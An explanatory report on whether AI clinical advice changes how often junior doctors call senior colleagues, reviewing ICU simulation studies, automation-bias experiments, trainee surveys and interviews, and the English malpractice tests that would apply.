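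Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert for a patient with leukaemia. She believed the leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count behind the alert. Her hospital's rules let her override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she said she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood that the protocol required.

Two cases can't show how often this happens, or how often the nurse is wrong. A hospital also has good reason to want a second opinion before anyone abandons a sepsis protocol, and the Royal College of Physicians advises the same for a NEWS that seems too high. But under the rule Beebe described, a nurse can follow the alert without anyone's permission, while one who doubts it has to find a doctor, interrupt them and accept the blame for a mistake. With several false alarms for every true one, many nurses who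 doubt an alert will be right, but following the protocol is still easiest for them.

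## Simulation experiments on wrong AI advice and calls for senior help

Simulations let researchers give doctors dangerous AI advice without putting real patients at risk. The researchers know which advice is wrong and can record every request for senior help. The experiment closest to the 3 a.m. case took place in a mock intensive care unit at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors at the bedside of a mannequin and showed them dosing advice from an invented AI tool. Some of the advice was dangerous, and the doctors could ask for senior help.

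### Two dangerous doses among six patients

The simulated patients had sepsis. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure that sepsis causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, and the best dose for an individual patient is often uncertain. Each doctor saw six patients and went through the same steps for each:

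1. The doctor assessed the patient using the mannequin, a monitor, a handover note and a paper chart. A researcher playing the bedside nurse gave standard answers to questions.
2. The doctor chose a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour. The doctor also rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior's support. Those who were already senior could ask for a second opinion.
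3. A screen showed the AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation.
4. The doctor said how far they agreed, then answered the questions about dose, confidence and senior help again.
5. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to give the doctor some reason to trust the tool. The doctors believed the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

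The experiment had 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. Doctors stopped the unsafe advice in 83 percent of cases and the safe advice in 29 percent. When the advice was unsafe, they either stopped it or asked for a senior opinion in 92 percent of cases.

The paper's abstract misleadingly reports the 92 percent as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice. The figure includes requests for senior help, and in about seven of the 76 trials the doctor asked for a senior but let the dangerous dose stand. The researchers only recorded these requests, and no senior answered. The abstract also compares the 92 percent with the 29 percent for safe advice, but the 29 percent counts only stops, not requests for help.

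In practice, doctors would probably stop fewer than 83 percent of unsafe recommendations. The researchers chose doses that most intensive care doctors would think inappropriate, and they accept that this may have inflated the stopping rate. The 29 percent stopping rate for safe recommendations also matters for audits of overrides. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, doctors who behaved as these did would stop 83 unsafe and 261 safe recommendations in every 1,000, so about three-quarters of their overrides would be of acceptable doses.

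### How much depends on the senior

Festor's team counted doctors with less than five years in intensive care as junior and the rest as senior, so some of the senior group may have been registrars still in training. Juniors asked for help in 70 percent of trials and seniors in 28 percent. These rates appear to cover trials with safe and unsafe advice together, because their standard errors are too small for the unsafe trials alone.

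Juniors stopped 79 percent of the unsafe recommendations by themselves, and seniors stopped 83 percent. With requests for help included, the figures were 94 and 91 percent. The paper describes the split between juniors and seniors as even in one place and gives 55 percent seniors in another. The second version, 17 juniors and 21 seniors, fits the percentages better and gives approximate counts:

| Unsafe recommendations | Juniors | Seniors |
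|---|---|---|
| Total | 34 | 42 |
| Doctor stopped it | 27 | 35 |
| Doctor did not stop it but asked for help | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 4 |

An overall rate of 83 percent is still slightly inconsistent with group rates of 79 and 83 percent. On these counts the overall rate would be 82 percent, so the discrepancy is probably a single trial. This hardly changes the result, but the numbers are small, and the whole benefit of escalation for juniors comes from about five trials.

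The difference in requests for help is far too large to be due to chance. The differences in stopping unsafe advice are not statistically significant, with or without escalation. The paper reports p-values of 0.11 and 0.12 for these differences, but its standard errors imply values above 0.6. The results therefore don't show that juniors are worse at spotting dangerous advice, or that they are safer once they can call someone.

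The 94 percent figure is also correct only if every call reaches a senior and the senior rejects the advice. Calls account for 15 of the 94 percentage points. If a share *s* of calls meets both conditions, juniors and their seniors together catch 79 + 15*s* percent of unsafe advice. If half the calls fail, they catch 86.5 percent, and the share of unsafe advice that gets through rises from 6 to 13.5 percent. The same failure rate would reduce the seniors' figure from 91 to 87 percent, so the juniors' small advantage would disappear.

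A senior who answers the call may still accept unsafe advice. If every call got through, but the senior rejected unsafe advice only as often as the seniors in the simulation did, the juniors' total would be about 91 percent. That figure may be too high, since the senior on the phone has not seen the patient and one doctor has already considered the advice without being alarmed by it.

Asking for help was also much easier in the simulation than it is on a ward. The researchers asked the doctors twice per patient whether they wanted help, and saying yes did not mean waking a senior doctor. A trainee at night has to think of calling and then risk the hostile reception that many staff described in interviews. The 70 percent figure is therefore a better estimate of how often juniors would like help than of how often they would get it.

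Doctors changed their prescription in 46 percent of all trials after seeing the AI's doses, and those whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion. In one scenario, the unsafe advice clearly shifted the vasopressor doses of the group as a whole, but the shift was not apparent among doctors who did not ask for help. This is encouraging, because the doctors who were swayed seem to have known that they were unsure. But it also makes an unanswered call look worse, because the doctor is left with a dose that the unsafe advice has already shifted.

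### Whether reassuring advice reduces calls

A junior doctor working at 3 a.m. may follow AI advice to wait instead of phoning a senior colleague. The Imperial data partly test this risk. Doctors asked for help in 40 percent of trials before seeing any advice, 57 percent after unsafe advice and 36 percent after safe advice. Only the increase after unsafe advice was statistically significant.

There is no good evidence here that safe advice stopped doctors from asking for help, or that it didn't. If we treat the two rates as independent, the true change could be anything from a 14-point fall, which would be a loss of about a third of the requests, to a 6-point rise.

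Fewer calls to seniors might even be welcome when the AI's advice is sound, since some of those calls would be unnecessary. The harmful case is advice that is both wrong and reassuring, which the Imperial experiment did not isolate. Its unsafe advice proposed extreme doses, which are alarming in themselves. An example of wrong but reassuring advice is a suggestion to repeat the vital signs in two hours when the patient is bleeding internally.

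A larger experiment provides some evidence on false reassurance, though it measured treatment decisions rather than calls for senior help. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They did the first three cases alone. In the next six, an AI model estimated how likely each condition was. In half of these six, the researchers had classed the model's estimate for at least one condition as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. They randomly assigned clinicians to see either these estimates or a message that the model "defers to you".

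| For the conditions with potentially harmful estimates | Clinician alone | Estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad estimates removed the extra overtreatment but left the undertreatment as high as before. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld estimate was not evidence for or against a condition, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. They may also have thought more about the conditions that had a visible score. Jabbour and colleagues did not offer them a senior to call, so the link to escalation is indirect. But if clinicians treat less when a tool withholds an estimate, they may also call for help less. A hospital should not assume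 that a tool that withholds uncertain estimates leaves its staff as alert as they would be without it.

### A nurse who argues and explanations that few consult

Each doctor in the Imperial simulation received two unsafe AI recommendations. After one of them, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's decision, using a script that covered the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position. The decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 trials. In the other two, junior doctors who had intended to stop a dangerous dose agreed to let it go ahead.

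No doctor changed in the safer direction when the nurse challenged them. If doctors accepted unsafe advice at the usual rate in these trials, about six of them had already accepted a dangerous dose by then. The numbers are tiny, and a scripted stranger has less influence than a nurse the doctor knows. Still, the result is not promising for the nurse in the 3 a.m. case, who has to argue against an AI adviser's suggestion as well as a low score.

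Designers often propose explanations as a defence against bad advice, because a doctor who can see why the AI recommends something should spot any flaw. The four explanations on the Imperial screen showed the predicted effect on short-term mortality, how far the advised dose outscored the alternatives, the five most influential pieces of patient data and the three most influential past cases. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. The equipment did not work well enough for the rest.

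Doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Looks at the recommendation itself accounted for almost all of the difference. Doctors looked at each explanation 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest one. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

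The doctors also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may have remembered what they needed, since they had just finished their assessment. But together with the rise in requests for help, this suggests that doctors who doubted the AI were more inclined to ask a person than to investigate for themselves. If so, on-screen explanations are a poor substitute for a senior doctor they can reach.

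### A language model in place of a senior

Some researchers have tested whether an AI adviser can bring a junior doctor up to a senior's standard, which would make many calls for senior help unnecessary. Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Bridging the experience gap*, recruited 32 junior anaesthetists with up to three years' training at a hospital in Guangdong, China. Each wrote plans for 20 cases on paper, covering airways, circulation, drugs and emergencies. Half, chosen at random, worked alone. The other half wrote a first plan, consulted DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese large language model, and then revised it. Sixteen seniors with at least 15 years' experience did the same cases without AI. Two experts scored the plans without knowing who had written them.

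| Score out of 100 | Juniors alone | Juniors with AI | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62 | 86 | 92 |
| Comprehensiveness | 54 | 84 | 91 |
| Safety | 71 | 90 | 94 |

The AI group did much better than juniors working alone, and random assignment makes this gain fairly convincing. Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the plans, since only the AI group had a separate step for revising them.

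The comparison with seniors is weaker. The four-point difference in safety was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with either no difference or a large one. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that juniors with AI "reached a level comparable to that of senior physicians". The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that would fit the data, runs from 6.8 points in the juniors' favour to 14.8 points in the seniors' favour. The original gap was about 24 points, so if the true difference were 14.8, the AI would have closed little more than a third of it.

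To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. If the limit were 5 points, this study could not have shown equivalence whatever the scores had been, because its interval extends almost 11 points either side of its centre. It would have needed four to five times as many doctors in each group, even if the true difference were zero.

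Other studies have made the same inference from even smaller groups. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* compared 28 doctors at four levels of experience, seven at each. Scores differed significantly between levels before the doctors saw a language model's suggestions but not afterwards, and the paper says the differences were "eliminated". By contrast, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a similar non-significant result for 42 doctors but warns against taking it as evidence that doctors at different levels benefit equally.

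Juniors in the anaesthesia study also missed most of the errors in the AI's advice, a more serious problem that the average scores don't show. Yang's team had planted errors in five of the 20 cases: two wrong doses, two failures to account for a reason not to use a treatment, and one misstatement of how quickly a drug acts and wears off. The team designed them to be easy for a senior to notice but easy for a tired or over-reliant junior to miss. The juniors noticed 22 of 80, or 28 percent. Yang's team credits seniors with 73 of 80, but the seniors never used the AI, so presumably they just avoided the same mistakes in their own plans, which is a different and probably easier task than noticing an error in confident, well-organised advice.

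The missed errors are hard to reconcile with the high scores. Two of the five drug cases contained a wrong dose, and juniors missed about two-thirds of those errors, yet the AI group scored 91.5 overall on the drug cases. Even with full marks on the other three, the group must have averaged about 79 on the two with errors. Either the raters marked plans with a wrong dose leniently, or some juniors avoided the error but were not counted as noticing it. The high safety score is therefore weak evidence that juniors with AI can do without a senior.

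The benefit also varied with the type of case. In airway management, where a mistake can kill within minutes, juniors with AI still scored 13 points below seniors, a significant difference. Yang's team advise against using such models for emergencies during surgery and would restrict them to work such as planning, review and training.

The juniors in this study missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors, whereas those at Imperial stopped 79 percent of the dangerous doses. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. The Imperial doses were extreme, and the researchers asked the doctors directly whether they would stop them. The anaesthesia errors were small flaws in otherwise sensible text, and nobody drew attention to them. Escalation also depends on noticing the error, because a junior who sees nothing wrong has no particular reason to call a senior.

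### How far experience protects

There is little evidence on whether wrong advice misleads juniors more than seniors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found concerns about patient safety in 31 of 140 studies, but only three suggested that vulnerability differed by role or experience. Most of the experiments that compare juniors with seniors found a difference in the same direction.

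In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw one of them, chosen at random. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77 percent of cases with sound estimates and 45 percent of cases with misleading ones. Residents in their last two years did so in 91 and 89 percent of cases, respectively.

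When the case was a cancer and the AI understated the risk, the early residents were right only 48 percent of the time. They rated their confidence in misleading estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for sound ones. The later residents rated the misleading estimates 1. The early residents therefore had some doubt but often followed the advice anyway. A doctor with such doubts has good reason to phone a senior, but the experiment did not offer that option. With ten residents in each group, the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain. The later residents had also all completed a placement in breast radiology, so that training may have helped them resist the misleading advice, rather than seniority in general.

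An older experiment found less protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less than inexperienced ones, but wrong suggestions still cut their accuracy by almost half. The table sets these results beside an exploratory breakdown by Jabbour and colleagues. In each pair, the first figure is accuracy with sound advice and the second is accuracy with wrong advice. In the last row, the comparison is with no AI.

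| Experiment | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80% to 20% | 82% to 46% |
| Breast imaging reports (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77% to 45% | 91% to 89% |
| Respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |

The last row is less relevant to trainees than it looks, because its less experienced group consists of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Residents are in the other group, with fellows and attendings. Jabbour's team did not test the difference between the groups for significance because the study was too small.

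*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that automation bias fell more steadily with experience among medical students and primary care doctors diagnosing ear infections. On its measure of this bias, values above 1 mean that the AI tends to mislead. Medical students scored 1.4, doctors with up to five years' experience 1.2, and those with 11 years or more 0.9.

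*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors trained in the use of AI by giving some of them wrong advice. Yang's team cite the trial and write that even doctors with this training can be misled by a fluent wrong answer.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that when software checks X-rays for collapsed lungs, junior doctors benefit most from correct alerts and are harmed most by wrong ones. But in the paper's own data, emergency medicine specialists improved by 43 percentage points on subtle cases, so a good tool can also find things that experienced doctors miss.

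*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AICare, a system used in Chinese hospitals that predicts risks such as death within a year for patients on dialysis. Seniors checked the data behind its predictions more than juniors did, inspecting points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors. With AICare, accuracy fell from 73 to 60 percent for three juniors and rose from 56 to 80 percent for five seniors.

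Neither change in accuracy was significant. Each clinician assessed five cases with the system and five without, so the fall in the juniors' accuracy amounts to two answers out of 15. The label "junior" is also doubtful, because the participant list shows that only one of the eight clinicians included in these accuracy figures had five years' experience or less. The group sizes add up only if the other two "juniors" were nurses with more than ten years' experience. Zhu and colleagues may be right that experts test an AI's reasoning while novices rely on it, but these data provide very little evidence about trainees.

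The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the tool is wrong, and most of these experiments made errors far more common than they would be with a good tool. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which four senior and four junior pathologists used a real model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3 percent. The pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those readings, but had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI.

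That is about one reading in 440, which is reassuring. But at most 39 of the 120 can have been cases that the pathologist got right unaided, so the wrong prediction overturned at least 31 percent of those correct diagnoses. Harm was rare because the model seldom gave bad advice, not because the pathologists were especially resistant to it. A hospital that buys a less accurate tool, or uses a good one on patients unlike those it was built for, should expect more harm from the same tendency to follow wrong advice.

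### What a senior adds

The Imperial calculation depends on the assumption that the senior will recognise the right answer. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested experienced doctors on much the same task in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 American intensive care physicians, each with at least three years in the field, written cases of complicated sepsis for which a panel of five experts had already rated the possible treatments. Without AI, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47 percent of the time. As a group, they chose an average of about eight different plans for each patient.

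Physicians who saw a single recommendation from a real AI model chose a top-rated treatment 56 percent of the time. This was not significantly different from the rate for unaided physicians, but it was far higher than the 32 percent that always following the advice would have achieved. Physicians often did better than the AI by adapting its poor advice, for instance by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the vasopressor. One said the AI made them think longer because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

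The physicians chose the AI's exact plan in 27 percent of decisions, compared with 8 percent without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor. Fifteen participants suggested that such a tool might be useful to less experienced staff, but Sivaraman and colleagues had no such staff in their sample, so the experiment cannot show whether trainees would adapt advice as successfully as these physicians did.

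A trainee who calls a senior about a complicated patient may therefore get sound reasoning but a different answer from the one another senior would have given. Seniors can also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of doctors looking for early cancer in the oesophagus, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. The 94 percent at Imperial covers only dangerous advice that a senior might catch, not sound advice that the same senior might talk a junior out of following.

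## What trainees say about asking AI before asking a senior

In the Imperial simulation, a researcher asked the doctors whether they wanted senior help. On a ward, a trainee who has consulted an AI adviser must decide without that prompt whether to phone the registrar. No published study appears to have asked trainees on hospital wards directly whether AI replaced, delayed or prompted such a call. The nearest evidence is one question in a Japanese survey and a set of German interviews that left out anyone then working in a hospital.

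### How many trainees use AI

The largest count comes from the records of OpenEvidence, an American company that runs an AI adviser for clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises a JAMA study of about 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians. Three of the study's authors were OpenEvidence staff. Residents and fellows had a use ratio of 1.84, meaning that their share of use was well above their share of the workforce. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and less than a seventh were about diagnosis. The share of questions from outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35 percent in one specialty to 88 percent in emergency medicine. The study covers only use, so it doesn't show whether doctors would once have asked a colleague in the other specialty or looked the answer up in a book.

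Surveys give lower and more varied figures, partly because their questions differ. In an early one, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Among Internal Medicine Residents*, 26 percent of 152 residents in North Carolina used language models professionally, and about a third of those users did so only for non-clinical work. *Physician awareness of, interest in, and current use of artificial intelligence* (Solmonovich, Kouba and colleagues, 2025) found that 28.8 percent of trainees and 17.4 percent of attendings used AI. Among 173 Italian neurology residents in *Education Research*, about 42 percent used AI in clinical practice at least weekly, and half said they often or always used it instead of textbooks. The RCP's *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI* reports that 69 percent of 305 UK physicians, not only trainees, said they used personal access to tools such as ChatGPT for clinical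 questions.

*Large language model use in oral and maxillofacial surgery training* (Kranc, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, which needs some care. Only 6 of the 81 residents who replied (7.4 percent) said that clinical work was their most frequent use of a language model, while 31 chose self-study. The survey covered American residents training to operate on the mouth, jaws and face. Kranc, Rojas and colleagues asked programme directors to pass on the link, and the 81 replies came from about 1,200 residents. Of those who replied, 42 used a language model at least monthly for learning or practice, and 79 (97.5 percent) had received no guidance on it from their programme.

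The 93 percent may include residents who used AI in caring for patients, because respondents could name only one main use, and 32 of the 81 named none. The survey also counted "answering a scientific or clinical question" as self-study, which could easily include a resident asking ChatGPT about a patient's swelling instead of phoning a senior. The response rate was about 7 percent, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the specialty. Some respondents said that older attendings still did not accept language models, which gives a resident a reason to use one without mentioning it.

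### Studying alone instead of asking the attending

Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, came closest to asking about calls to seniors. In January 2025 they attached a 29-item survey to a national examination that Japanese doctors can take in their first two years after medical school. About a third of the examinees, 2,989 doctors from 546 hospitals, completed it. Of the 2,850 who answered the question about AI, 1,124 (39 percent) used it as a search engine in clinical work. Most of these users did not rely on it heavily. To list possible diagnoses, 13 percent of them turned mainly to AI and 54 percent mainly to textbooks.

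One item asked residents whether they relied on self-study "instead of seeking advice from an attending physician" when they had questions. Among AI users, 67.9 percent agreed, compared with 57.5 percent of non-users. With samples this large, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its true size is probably between 7 and 14 percentage points.

The survey can't establish that AI is replacing the attending, because residents who already preferred to work things out alone may have taken up AI more readily. Miwa and colleagues adjusted some of their other comparisons for factors such as hospital type and examination score, but not this one.

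Another explanation is that some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content. The researchers defined an AI user as someone who agreed with a statement about using AI, so people who agree readily would be more common among the "users" and also more likely to endorse self-study, even if AI had no effect on whom they asked. Consistent with this, AI users agreed more often than non-users with every statement about AI's limits, ethics and bedside practice. For example, 79 percent of users and 72 percent of non-users said that they examined patients thoroughly when they suspected an infection.

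Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would explain why only about one AI user in ten studied alone instead of asking, and well over half of the non-users also studied alone. Most of what keeps young doctors in Japan from asking an attending therefore does not depend on AI. The item also covered "questions" in general, so a resident could look up antibiotic doses alone every evening and still phone at once about a patient whose blood pressure was falling.

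### Trainees with no senior at hand

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, give the fullest account in trainees' own words. The Heidelberg University Hospital team interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice (family medicine) in south-west Germany between March and June 2026. They had approached 48 trainees, mostly through training seminars. The video interviews averaged 38 minutes and covered how the trainees used language models in their reasoning, how they handled uncertainty, and their views on ethics and training. All 17 had used AI, and 15 used it daily or several times a week.

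Nine trainees described using AI to confirm a judgement they had already made. The researchers define this category partly as "Reassurance from the AI instead of from the postgraduate trainer". One of the nine said that a trainee alone in a practice without a senior physician is more inclined to ask AI, and added, "In the hospital you just call the senior physician."

The code combines checking a diagnosis with AI and skipping a conversation with the trainer, which affect escalation very differently. A trainee can do the first without the second. The paper lists the participants under each code, and three of the nine were also among the six who said they still took uncertain cases to trainers or colleagues. For these three, at least, AI had not replaced the trainer altogether. The codes don't show whether the other six of the nine ever skipped a conversation they would otherwise have had.

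None of the 17 trainees was working in a hospital at the time, because the researchers excluded those on inpatient rotations. The interviews are therefore evidence about doctors in small practices. Their only direct comparison with hospital is one interviewee's remark, which suggests that trainees there phone a senior instead of asking AI. The remark makes it sound easier to reach a senior in hospital than many trainees find it. *First-year residents' experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments* reports that only the largest of five emergency departments reliably had consulting physicians on site around the clock. Residents said that on evening and night shifts they had less access to senior support and needed a stronger reason to seek it. If trainees turn to AI because no senior is available, hospitals at night may resemble the German practices more than the remark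 implies.

The Heidelberg interviews also suggest why a trainee who has asked AI might not call a senior. Trainees often call because they are unsure, and 11 of the 17 said that AI reduced their uncertainty. Nine, including five of those 11, described the risk of false security. One said that agreement from the AI removed some doubt but left "an aftertaste". Seven thought that general practitioners were more tempted to accept an answer uncritically because their field is wide and they have no colleagues nearby, and three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. The trainees relied mostly on their own knowledge and on standard references to catch mistakes. One pointed out that recognising a wrong answer takes "a certain amount of knowledge", which trainees may lack on the questions that are worth a call.

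The trainees were clearer about who is accountable than about how AI might affect their own sense of responsibility. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the doctor and can't be passed to the AI. Seven were concerned that AI might make doctors feel less responsible, and five of those seven had also said that responsibility stays with the doctor. So a trainee can know who will have to answer for a decision and still feel that the decision was shared.

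### Reasons to ask the tool, and reasons to call afterwards

Trainees have obvious reasons to try the tool first. It replies in seconds, it can't lose its temper, and nobody else learns what they didn't know. Companies advertise the speed of their products. *How Residents Are Using Doximity Ask as as a Pre-Rounds Thinking Tool* (Alperin, 2026), an advertisement on the company Doximity's website, describes a resident whose "attending is tied up" and offers the company's product as an "AI attending". It is better evidence of the market Doximity sees than of what residents do.

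Trainees report that speed and availability matter to them. The Heidelberg trainee quoted above turned to AI because no senior was nearby, and four of the 17 said it sped up their decisions. The other two reasons have weaker support. There is good evidence that trainees are afraid to ask questions. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Surgical Trainee Psychological Safety*, surgical trainees were reluctant to ask faculty questions because doing so might reveal gaps in their knowledge, and some recalled being publicly humiliated after a wrong answer. But that study was not about AI, and none of the Heidelberg codes describes a trainee choosing AI to avoid a rebuke. The motive is still plausible, and trainees may not want to admit it to an interviewer.

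One resident's account comes closer to describing the fear of exposing ignorance. Writing for an orthopaedic surgery blog, Arias (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about a case at 2 a.m. while on call, then presenting the case to the attending as if the thinking were the resident's own. ChatGPT let the resident "sound knowledgeable without being knowledgeable" until an attending asked a second or third question. Attendings decide how closely to supervise partly from how well a trainee presents a case, so a trainee who presents AI's reasoning as their own may get less supervision than they need, even though they спoke to the attending.

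AI could also improve the call to a senior. The doctor in the 3 a.m. case might ask an AI adviser what could make a man grey and clammy two days after bowel surgery, and see that one possible cause is a leak where the bowel was joined. A busy registrar can answer "Could this be a leak, and should he have a scan tonight?" more easily than "he doesn't look right". A trainee who can name a specific danger may also find it easier to wake someone.

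The evidence that trainees ask AI before asking a senior is mostly anecdotal. Patri (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in residency education and family medicine*, recalls a resident who used ChatGPT to answer a clinical question, then came to ask whether the answer was right. In *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025), Kimberly Lomis, who works on medical education at the American Medical Association, says that "very few" of the residents she talks to want a quick answer from AI. She says most use it for administrative work or as a sounding board. Patri and Lomis are both educators, so they hear from residents who are willing to discuss their use of AI. Patri would not have heard from a resident who felt reassured by ChatGPT's answer and went back to work.

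In the Heidelberg interviews, 14 of the 17 interviewees used AI for ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered. This could help them ask the trainer a more precise question, but none of the study's codes describes AI prompting a call to a senior or giving someone the confidence to make one. The only measured increase in requests for help was in the Imperial simulation, after dangerous advice. Trainees' reports therefore suggest that they ask AI because it is fast and available. The reports give a few hints that trainees sometimes ask AI instead of a senior, and hardly any evidence that it improves their calls to seniors.

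### Calls that nobody made

Better surveys would help, but no survey can capture everything that matters for escalation. Trainees can remember deciding not to phone a senior, but they would find it much harder to say whether they would have phoned without the AI. If its answer settled their doubt quickly, the idea of calling may never have occurred to them. They are also unlikely to report advice that was wrong but reassuring, because they may have gone home before the patient got worse and may never hear about it.

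Respondents may also have described their AI use in the way they thought acceptable, as Dreher et al. and Kranc et al. both warn. The Heidelberg interviewer was also a general practice trainee, which may have made it easier for participants to be frank, but some of them already knew the researchers through work.

Studies in hospitals have not shown whether trainees ask AI before asking a senior. Aronoff and Mueller (2026), in *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, surveyed residents at the University at Buffalo about the resources they use while caring for patients, not about whom they phone. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, studied a two-month pilot of ChatGPT in a hospital medicine division at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, but the participants were physicians and advanced practice providers, not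 trainees. At the start, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned using it for clinical reasoning, and at the end 5 of 17 did. They might have learned to distrust it for such work, but the surveys were small and anonymous, and different people may have answered each time. The researchers asked about uses, benefits and concerns, and relied on self-reports rather than the system's logs.

Researchers could match logs of AI questions by time with a hospital's phone and pager records to measure how often a call follows a question, and how soon. These records would not identify calls that AI had prevented. Researchers could detect those only by comparing groups, for instance by randomly assigning the tool to some wards. Suppose that trainees without AI call a senior for roughly 20 of every 100 worrying patients, and trainees with AI call for roughly 17. If the groups were large enough, that difference would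 be real. Even equal totals could hide a change, because AI might prevent six calls and prompt six others. To find out whether patients were safer, researchers would also have to review which of them had needed a senior.

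## Malpractice law for trainees, supervisors and hospitals when AI advises

When a patient is harmed after nobody called for senior help, a court may have to decide whether a competent doctor would have called. Judges have hardly ever had to decide this in a case involving an AI adviser. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, writes that very few AI cases of any kind have reached the English courts, and *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine* describes a similar lack of precedent in American malpractice law. Lawyers therefore reason from older cases about trainees, telephone advice and absent supervisors. Those cases fit quite well because the dispute is usually about what a person did with the advice.

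### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant, who is the patient or the patient's family, must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Duty is rarely disputed, because hospital staff owe one to every patient they treat. If the doctor in the 3 a.m. case makes a terrible decision but the patient recovers exactly as he would have anyway, the family cannot sue for negligence, because the decision caused no damage.

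English courts use the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, to decide whether a doctor has breached the duty of care. The doctor must show the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession, and is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision, even if others would not. In a later case, Bolitho, the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis.

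To prove causation, the claimant must show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. In England, damages are all or nothing. Suppose an operation at 5 a.m. would have given the man in the 3 a.m. case a 45 percent chance of survival. His family's claim over his death would fail, because he would probably have died anyway. If his chance had been 55 percent, they would win full damages. Some American states compensate for the lost chance itself.

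In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a lawyers' group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that these ordinary tests also cover harm from AI. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

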